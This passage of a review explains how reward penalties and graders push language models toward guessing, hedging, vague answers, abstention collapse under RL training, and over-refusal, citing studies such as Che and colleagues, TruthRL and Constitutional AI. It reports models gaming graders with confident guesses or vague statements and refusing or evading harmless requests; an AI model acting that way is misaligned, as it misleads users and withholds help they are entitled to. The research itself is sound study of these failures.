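Hedging is harder to penalize than abstention, because a grader that checks for false statements can miss a vague phrase. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses this problem in image captioning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote long captions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged them by listing how each differed from a reference caption, checking the differences against the image and recording the errors. A caption that called a red car "red or orange" might avoid the penalty for a wrong color.

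The judge already had instructions to treat such hedges as errors when the image was clear, but the team also added a separate deduction. A program counted phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", allowed one per 90 words, and cut the reward by about 10% for each extra one. Five extra hedges cut it by 39%.

The trained model produced 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words without the deduction and 0.89 with it, just under the free allowance of about 1.1. False claims went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and omissions from 0.76 to 0.80, changes small enough to be chance in a test of 160 images. About half the hedges disappeared without a rise in false claims, so the model apparently hadn't needed them to express real doubt. The comparison shows that penalizing hedging reduces it, but doesn't establish that the judge's scores had created the habit.

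The weights on other errors also had a clear effect. The judge usually rated a false claim as a level 3 error, an omission as level 2 and a lapse of style as level 1. With equal weights, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 omissions. When a level 3 error was penalized 1.28 times as heavily as a level 2 error, they averaged 1.60 and 0.76. At 1.33 times, they averaged 1.32 and 0.92. (The relative weight on style errors changed as well.) Small increases in the penalty ratio therefore led to fewer false claims and more omissions, as decision theory predicts.

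A less detailed grader made the model more cautious. When the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, with instructions to penalize false claims more than omissions, the model learned to write much shorter captions that made fewer false claims but left out more of the image. Its average score on a public captioning benchmark fell from 69.5 before reinforcement learning to 65.8 when the judge had no reference caption, and to 67.9 when the judge had one.

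### How training can overshoot the threshold

In these experiments, the penalties changed behavior roughly as expected. But Che and colleagues found that when right answers score +1, wrong answers −λ and abstentions 0, a model that learns in small steps can overshoot Chow's threshold and end up abstaining on nearly every question, including ones it would almost certainly get right.

Suppose the model first decides whether to answer, and answers with probability

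σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)).

The number v, called the gate logit, is what training adjusts. At v = 2 the model answers 88% of the time, at v = 0 half the time, and at v = −7 only 0.09% of the time. If its answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is m = (1 + λ)p − λ, and the expected score overall is σ(v) × m. The reward gradient, which is the rate at which the expected score changes with v, is

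σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0009 when v is −7. At −7 the model almost never answers, so it gets very little training signal about whether answering would have earned a higher reward.

The KL penalty ought to prevent this by pulling the policy back toward the starting model, which is why Che and colleagues call it an anchor. If the starting model's gate logit is v₀, the KL divergence changes with v at the rate σ′(v) × (v − v₀). Subtracting β times this from the reward gradient gives the total push on v:

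σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The same shrinking factor multiplies both terms. With β = 0.01 and a starting model that answers 88% of the time (v₀ = 2), the anchor pulls v back with a strength of 0.005 when v has fallen to 0. When v has fallen to −7, it is 4.5 times as far from v₀, but the pull is about 60 times weaker.

The total KL penalty for abstaining on everything is also small, at β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question. Reversing the two distributions in the KL divergence would make the penalty for total abstention infinite, but standard RLHF doesn't do this.

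A vanishing gradient explains why a silent model stays silent. It doesn't explain why the model stops answering questions it knows, since m is positive for those and pushes v up. Che and colleagues show that the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average chance of being right is below the answer threshold.
- Abstention is a separate action that the model can take during training.
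- The questions share a bounded readout. The same few parameters turn the model's internal signal of confidence into a decision to answer, and that signal varies only within a fixed range.

About 80% of the questions in the main experiment were hard, with around a 25% chance of a correct answer, and 20% were easy, with around a 95% chance. At λ = 4.5, answering a hard question scores −3.1 on average and answering an easy one scores 0.7. The average over the mixture is about −2.4, so training pushes any parameter that shifts all the gates together toward abstention, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on easy questions as well as hard ones. If each question had its own gate, training would open the gates for easy questions and close those for hard ones, as Chow's rule requires.

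The model can recover if it learns to separate easy questions from hard ones sharply enough. With a bounded signal, the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation needed. In one set of simulations, a model with an unbounded signal recovered after about 10,000 units of training time, while one with a weak, bounded signal still answered no questions after 10 million.

A developer could easily miss the collapse because the reward curve looks like steady improvement. The average reward starts below zero because the model is losing points on hard questions. As the model stops answering, the average rises toward zero, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

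### How group normalization changes the penalty

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as Liang and colleagues did. The model generates a group of outputs for each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that output.

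If seven outputs in a group of eight abstain and one gives a wrong answer, with λ at 4.5, the rewards are seven zeros and −4.5. The average is −0.56, the standard deviation is 1.49, and the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. If λ were 1, the average would be −0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, but the advantage would still be −2.65. A lone right answer gets +2.65. When all but one of a group of G outputs abstain, the remaining answer has an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

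Training proceeds as if the penalty λ were 1, whatever value the developer chose, so the answer threshold becomes 50%. With λ at 4.5, the threshold should be 82%. The algorithm would therefore reinforce answers to questions on which the model has, say, a 60% chance of being right, although the grader's rule gives those answers a negative expected score.

This happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, λ still pushes the model toward abstaining on such questions. The two pressures balance at an answer rate of roughly 1/G, so the group size G determines how often the model answers, even though group size is unrelated to how harmful errors are.

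If all the outputs in a group abstain, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Some methods discard such groups and generate more, but Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the expected update from the reward per output generated.

The effect was also checked on real questions by training a four-parameter gate on top of an unchanged language model. Once answers were rare enough, the push on the gate did not depend on λ, which was set to 1, 4 and 9 with groups of 64 and 256.

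### The collapse in language models

The main experiments trained whole models on short factual questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and PopQA. The first token of each output had to be a symbol for either answering or abstaining, so Che and colleagues could read the exact probability that the model would answer. Their training algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization could not have caused the results.

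The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B three times with different random seeds and tested it on 500 easy questions that it had not seen in training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had still kept its knowledge, because when the researchers forced it to answer the same questions, it was right 94–97% of the time. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, they could show with 95% confidence that its chance of being right stayed above the answer threshold at every check.

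A control experiment used the same questions and random numbers but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, leaving their KL penalty in place. In all three runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout training. The losses on hard questions had therefore caused the collapsed models to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient in those models was zero and the KL penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control had a size of 108.

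The larger Qwen2.5 7B was already cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when offered the option to abstain. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many easy questions remained unanswered. In the control, the median rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0. The recovery fits the theory's prediction of a slow escape, but Che and colleagues ran this model only once, so the timing may not be typical.

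### Training a confidence report

The remedy is to train the model to report its confidence, as described earlier. The model always answers during training, and only the finished system abstains. Other methods, including the one in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, also train models to report their chances of being right. Under the Brier score, if a model reports confidence c when its true chance of being right is p, training pushes the report by 2(p − c). If it reports 0 when its true chance is 90%, the push is 1.8, close to the largest possible, because no extra factor shrinks the correction when the report is badly wrong.

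With the Brier score alone, however, a model could raise its score by getting hard questions wrong every time and reporting no confidence. A calibrated model with probability p of being right has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.79 when p is 30% and 1 when p is 0. Che and colleagues add a reward of 2 points for a right answer, which raises the expected total to 1.39 when p is 30% and leaves it at 1 when p is 0. Any reward above 1 point removes the incentive to become less accurate.

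In simulations with λ at 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions. The model with a trained confidence report answered 44%, and the model that could abstain during training answered none. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, training the confidence report raised coverage, the share of questions the system answers, from 47% to around 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

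The smaller model's confidence reports were a poor guide at first. Its coverage started at 47%, even though it was right more than 90% of the time on the relevant questions. The reports also came from a simple function of the model's internal state, and Che and colleagues did not test whether a model could learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

Their evidence is also limited to two language models from one family, questions with short answers that a program could check, and a mixture the researchers chose so that answering everything would lose points. Such a mixture may not be unusual. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, uses λ = 1, and at its launch in 2025 only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. A model that abstains by writing a sentence, without a designated first token, might behave differently. The incentive to report confidence honestly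 would also weaken if the grader were a language model that gave some credit for hedged answers.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with λ = 1 and reported large gains without a collapse. They also trained the same models with a reward of −1 for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer. The comparison changes only the score for abstention. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could consult retrieved documents:

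| Score for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Scoring abstentions 0 instead of −1 eliminated about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with about 4 right ones. This is because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer and both score −1, neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention scores 0, training makes abstaining more likely.

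Qwen2.5 7B without documents still abstained on 91% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require several steps of reasoning. The version that lost a point for abstaining got only 13% of these questions right, so widespread abstention was reasonable with a threshold of 50%. However, it reduced the share of right answers to 3.6%.

Che and colleagues give several reasons why their theory is compatible with these results and with *TIAR* (2026), another method that improved abstention without a collapse. Both used λ = 1, the value that group normalization imposes anyway, so the penalty did not change. Careful selection of questions or access to documents may also have raised average accuracy above 50%, so answering every question would not have lost points overall. Where average accuracy was lower, the rising reward could have hidden a collapse in progress.

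The point about accuracy is less convincing for the runs without documents. Before training, Wei and colleagues' two models got 31% and 40% of the CRAG questions right. If the training questions were about as hard, answering all of them lost points on average. Yet after training, the models answered 34% and 55% of the test questions, so some other condition for the collapse was probably missing.

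The decision to abstain may have been less tightly linked across questions than in Che and colleagues' experiments. In Wei and colleagues' training records, abstention became more common in groups that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and less common in groups that also contained a right answer. The model was learning to abstain on some questions and answer others, which the collapsed Qwen models had failed to do.

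## Factual answers, where graders often punish doubt

Wei and colleagues' Llama model almost never abstained when abstaining carried the same penalty as a wrong answer. Many graders of factual answers also score the two the same, usually at zero. The penalty ratio is then zero, and decision theory predicts confident guesses. Excess hedging should appear only where a grader penalizes a false answer more than an admission of doubt.

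### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading perpetuates hallucinations, by which they mean plausible falsehoods. They call a grader binary if it gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some answer must be right, and the list of possible answers is finite, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero.

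The advantage of guessing can be tiny. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gains about 0.003 points on average by naming a random date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

A larger case is SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers and few wrong ones, and the benchmark counts unattempted questions separately, but developers often quote only the share of right answers. *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, although it gave 49 more wrong answers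 per 100 questions. Any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04 points per wrong answer, would reverse the ranking.

The same problem can discourage developers from adopting a fix. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument that appeared in *Nature*, tested a simple consistency check on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors imply these percentages:

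| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions and cost between 3 and 13 right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. A penalty of 0.6 points per error would be enough to favor it for all four. (Kalai and colleagues also ran a version in which the question stated the scoring rule.)

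### What ten popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks to see how common binary grading is. They drew from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and also included SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

| Benchmarks | How they score an answer | Credit for "I don't know" |
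|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Program checks whether the output follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Software passes its tests | None |
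| WildBench | Language model grades the output from 1 to 10 | Partial |

WildBench, the only one of these benchmarks to give any credit for abstaining, may still score a false answer above an honest abstention. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to an output that "does not help the user solve the problem meaningfully", which describes "I don't know" reasonably well, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations. Language model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, which increases the incentive to bluff.

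The survey covers prominent benchmarks, so its nine-in-ten figure doesn't describe benchmarks in general. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them expressing doubt earns credit. In one, the Bias Benchmark for QA, a model reads about a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and is asked who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

Leaderboards have also changed since the survey. In late 2025 the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combined ten evaluations, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in September because the best models' scores had little room left to improve. The index now includes AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for each wrong answer (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). A separate index from the company includes the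 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with an added option to decline.

Benchmarks are not training rewards, so the survey alone can't show that binary grading makes models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their scores. That is plausible, but neither of their papers measures this effect by following a model through training. The direct evidence comes from training experiments such as those by Wei and colleagues. Liang and colleagues also did a training run without unanswerable questions, in which abstaining never earned a reward, and its results support the same conclusion.

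Developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards. OpenAI says it prefers a right answer to no answer, and no answer to a wrong one, and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy.

### Falsehoods that begin in pretraining

A confident falsehood can also arise before any grader sees the model. Kalai and colleagues prove this for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. They call a fact a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data. With N training examples, the share of false outputs from a pretrained model is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

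s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples that are singletons, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, N is 100 million, E is 364 and δ is zero, the bound is about 18%. The bound holds even if every training example is true and many of them say "I don't know".

The result applies to models before further training. It explains why there are falsehoods for a grader to punish, so an unhedged false answer isn't by itself a sign of a bad grader. A grader that penalized errors might remove such answers, while a binary grader provides no incentive to remove them.

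### A penalty for sounding unsure

Human preferences can penalize doubt more directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with models from 2023. It used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score 30 common ways to begin an answer to questions about capital cities. Plain openings, as in "It's Nouakchott", averaged 4.03. Strengthened ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") averaged 0.82, and weakened ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott") averaged −1.86.

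The reward model therefore scored plain openings above emphatically confident ones, but it also scored them 5.89 points above openings weakened by phrases such as "I think." Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that raters would choose the plain output over the weakened one 99.7% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would learn to drop "I think" whether or not its answer was right.

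The raters whose choices trained the reward model had shown a much milder bias against doubt. Zhou and colleagues searched its training data and found weakened language in 5.02% of the texts that raters had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. In direct comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of about 45 to 55, the matching gap in reward would be 0.2. Training may have amplified a slight preference, but the two tests aren't equivalent, because the openings differed in little besides their expression of confidence, while the texts in the training data differed in many ways. Raters may also have rejected some weakened texts because their answers were worse.

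A comparison of training stages fits the same explanation. Pretrained versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 produced more weakened than strengthened statements, while versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning alone had not reversed the pattern in GPT-3, which suggests that reinforcement learning did. These models are several generations old, so the scores are better evidence of how a preference can pass from raters to a policy than of how current reward models behave.

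Leaving out doubt affects how people use an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the start of an answer to a hard question about capitals and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They treated plain openings like confident ones, relying on each nearly 90% of the time, but relied on openings that expressed doubt about 10% of the time.

### How often models hedge when they are wrong

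More recent models still don't flag most of their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions in May 2026. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

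The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but a user who double-checked only the hedged answers would have missed 75.3% of the errors. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Sadi and colleagues summarize this with an AUROC of 0.56. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer would sound less sure than a randomly chosen right one 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%.

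On the complete questions, the models answered 98.3% of the time and got 39.1% of those answers wrong. When the key detail was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and answered the rest, getting 52.0% of those answers wrong. The models hedged on 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed.

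The 75.3% figure depends on a narrow definition of a hedge. Phrases such as "I think" and "might" counted, but "likely" and "generally" fell into the same middle category as plain statements. The two raters initially agreed only moderately on how to apply the scale, so they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The models also had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have suppressed caveats, and half the questions were incomplete by design. The results therefore don't give the rate for ordinary conversations or the leading commercial models.

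The findings fit a penalty ratio near zero, because a model under such a penalty would answer nearly everything and rarely admit doubt. They also fit a model that was sure of its wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues could read only the text, because the service they used returned no probabilities.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The model has no search tool and is prompted to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, sorts the answers into right, partially right, wrong and not attempted.

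In the main score, a partially right answer earns 0, like an abstention. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

wrong / (partially right + wrong + not attempted).

The denominator is every question the model failed to answer fully correctly. The rate therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one. It is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong, which can be very different. The first two columns below come from Jackson and colleagues' results for late 2025, and the others follow from them:

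| Model | Right, all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than a third of GPT-5's hallucination rate, but when it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often. It answered fewer questions correctly and abstained far more often. Haiku is therefore the better choice for a user who wants few false statements per 100 questions, but not for one who mainly wants to trust the answers it gives.

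The rates still varied widely in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The model guessed when it lacked an answer even though it ranked second in accuracy on the same benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

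Astra thus gave a wrong answer in 59 of every 100 cases where it failed to give the right one, and Argon did so in 4. Such a gap would be surprising if binary leaderboards put equal pressure on every developer. Developers may have trained with different penalties for error, or some models may recognize gaps in their knowledge better than others. The hallucination rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show how many right answers a cautious model withheld. A model that abstained on every question would have had a hallucination rate of 0% and a score of 0 on the main index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

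An easier test of abstention uses questions that have no right answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on classifying 200 microbes with invented names, and the models could reply "NA" for an unknown species. They made up a classification in 33.6% of cases, but individual rates ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 correctly replied "NA" 97.5% of the time, although GPT-5 at high effort had an 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. A model that often guesses about obscure facts may still abstain when a name is unfamiliar and the prompt offers a way to do so.

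### Vague answers that score well

The evidence so far comes mostly from questions with short, checkable answers. In longer answers, a model can also avoid being wrong by saying little that anyone could check. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether graders favor such vagueness, and suggests that raters penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false.

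The experiment used 100 questions, most of them asked by researchers about work on language technology. For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without detail, then rewrote that version to be concrete again at roughly the same length. The comparison was between these two rewrites, not between a rewrite and an original, so that traces of the rewriting itself would not decide the outcome. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preferences called Skywork, scored both versions. Three general models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between them.

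The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs. Their choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The general models also chose vague answers more often than people did.

Paid participants judged the pairs for most features in the study, such as length and jargon. The questions about vagueness needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They agreed with one another fairly well, but they knew what the study was about, and other readers might mind vagueness less.

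The vague answers may also have scored higher partly because of their format. In one example from the paper, the vague answer has eight labeled headings, while the concrete one is ordinary prose. In a separate test, the same reward models scored the more structured of two answers higher 89.5% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make only the rejected answer vague. Further training on 1,000 such pairs reduced the rate at which the reward models favored the vague version by 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2). Disagreement with the human judges fell by 22.7 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

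A combined correction for vagueness, length and jargon was a little weaker, lowering the preference for vague answers from about 61% to 38.5% and the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

These results concern the graders. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the results don't show that a policy's answers would become more specific. The new pairs also include vagueness only in rejected answers, so a reward model could learn to mark down every general answer, even when the evidence supports nothing more precise.

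In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow the evidence in a prompt when a user who claimed authority insisted on the opposite. Without a minimum length, the policy drifted toward short, hedged outputs, which averaged fewer than 60 tokens by step 400.

Their reward can give a noncommittal answer a middling score. A separate model estimated whether each output agreed with a reference answer, contradicted it or did neither. The first part of the reward was highest when the output didn't contradict the reference, the second was highest when it agreed, and the third gave credit for agreement and subtracted for contradiction. If the evidence goes against the user and the three parts have equal weight, an output that clearly agrees with the reference scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, one that clearly contradicts it scores 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and one that commits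 to nothing scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If the model has probability p of choosing the right side, committing scores 4p − 1 on average, which beats the noncommittal answer only when p exceeds 50%.

Mohsin and colleagues added a deduction for noncommittal phrases. In the simplified example, a deduction of one point would lower the threshold to 25%. But their detector looks for particular phrases, so a vague answer that used none of them could still avoid the deduction.

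### How one grader can punish doubt and reward vagueness

A reward model that penalizes admissions of doubt can favor vague answers over specific ones. It will mark down "I think it opened in 1887, but I'm not sure" even if the date is right, but it can give credit for "the late nineteenth century" because that answer is true and expresses no doubt.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for the right year and −1 for a wrong one. It deducts half a point for any admission of doubt and gives 0.4 points for a true but general answer. The model is certain of the period but not of the year:

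| Answer | 40% sure of the year | 60% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1887" | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "1887, but I'm not sure" | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "The late nineteenth century" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "I don't know" | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

To score best, the model should name the year if it is more than 70% sure and otherwise give the period, without expressing doubt in either case. Doubling the deduction for doubt would not change this, because neither answer expresses any.

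The outcome depends on how much precision the grader requires. A program that accepts only the exact year would give the general answer no credit, so the model would have to choose between guessing and abstaining. AA-Omniscience falls in between. One of its questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially right, which scores 0 and isn't counted as a hallucination. A model that is unsure of the decimal can therefore round without risk, but it gets the same score as if it had abstained.

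A grader that penalizes false claims more than vague ones can thus push a model toward vague answers, as decision theory predicts, while the model still sounds confident throughout. Sadi and colleagues looked for phrases such as "I think" and "might", so their coding would not count a vague date like "the late nineteenth century" as a hedge.

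## Sensitive requests, where graders punish harmful help most

Many graders of factual answers penalize a wrong guess no more than an admission of ignorance. For requests that might be harmful, graders usually penalize harmful help more than needless refusal. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent to someone who means to use it, people may die and the developer faces a scandal, whereas refusing a chemistry student's innocent question only wastes some of the student's time. A developer who weighs the errors this way will make the penalty for harmful help much larger, and a model that maximizes its score should then refuse some requests that are probably harmless.

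*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) argues that refusing safe requests limits a model's usefulness but doesn't obviously cause harm, so developers may reasonably tolerate some of these refusals in exchange for far fewer unsafe answers. But a refusal can sometimes do significant harm, for example to a parent who asks about signs of self-harm and may need the answer that night.

Raters who compare two outputs never have to choose between a harmful answer and a needless refusal, because both outputs respond to the same request, which is either harmful or harmless. One example is the labeling program that Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. It ranks outputs in five grades, with unjustified refusal second to last and harmful compliance last. Under its rules, no single prompt can produce both of those grades, so the program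 never compares them and their order has no effect on the labels.

As with factual answers, the penalty ratio depends on how strongly raters agree. Suppose 98% of raters prefer a refusal when the request is harmful, and 75% prefer an answer when it is harmless. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into reward gaps of 3.89 and 1.10, a ratio of 3.5, so the best policy is to refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 22%. If only 60% preferred an answer when the request was harmless, the threshold would fall to 9%.

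Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 of their program's pairs, repeating the training five times. On average it refused 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts and 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones. These two rates alone don't show how much of the over-refusal came from the labels.

### Evasive assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case of this problem at Anthropic. Crowdworkers had two kinds of conversation with the models. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful output. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful output, which training then counted as the worse of the two. Many of the early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed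 displeasure.

Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness. A model can score very well on a provocative prompt by replying "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognize such prompts and is easier to learn than being helpful. Raters had also picked out the worst outputs, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to decline a request well. The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy because β was only 0.001. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

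Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, later read about 4,200 outputs that raters had preferred in the harmlessness data. Only 11.8% declined properly or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 43.7% were harmful, but less harmful than the alternative. The remaining 44.5% were failures, such as repeated questions or nonsense. Choosing a failed answer over a toxic one makes sense in a single pair, but many such choices can teach a model that failure is a good response to a sensitive topic. The dataset also gives every pair equal weight, whether the prompt is about a violent crime or alphabet soup.

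*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. The team attributed this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasiveness. Their new method used a model instead of crowdworkers to judge harm. It also added an earlier stage, in which a model criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers and the team fine-tuned on the rewrites.

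The team describes the new assistant as "virtually never evasive" because it explained its objections to harmful requests. That describes how the assistant declined, but doesn't show how many harmless requests it refused. Too much training led the model to scold users or assure them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

The same paper offers some evidence that evasiveness depended on what raters were told to reward. Raters had simply chosen the less harmful output in earlier comparisons, but were now told to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under the new instructions, the harmlessness rating of an assistant trained on the old human preferences fell late in training. The researchers suspect it was becoming more evasive, which the old instructions would probably have rewarded. They had also switched rater suppliers, so the instructions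 may not explain the whole change.

Over-refusal drew wide attention in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on them, reports that false refusals became more common as the developers added safety data. The rate was still only about 0.05% on ordinary requests for help, but it was much higher on borderline prompts, where a word such as "bomb" could trigger a false refusal.

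### How researchers measure over-refusal

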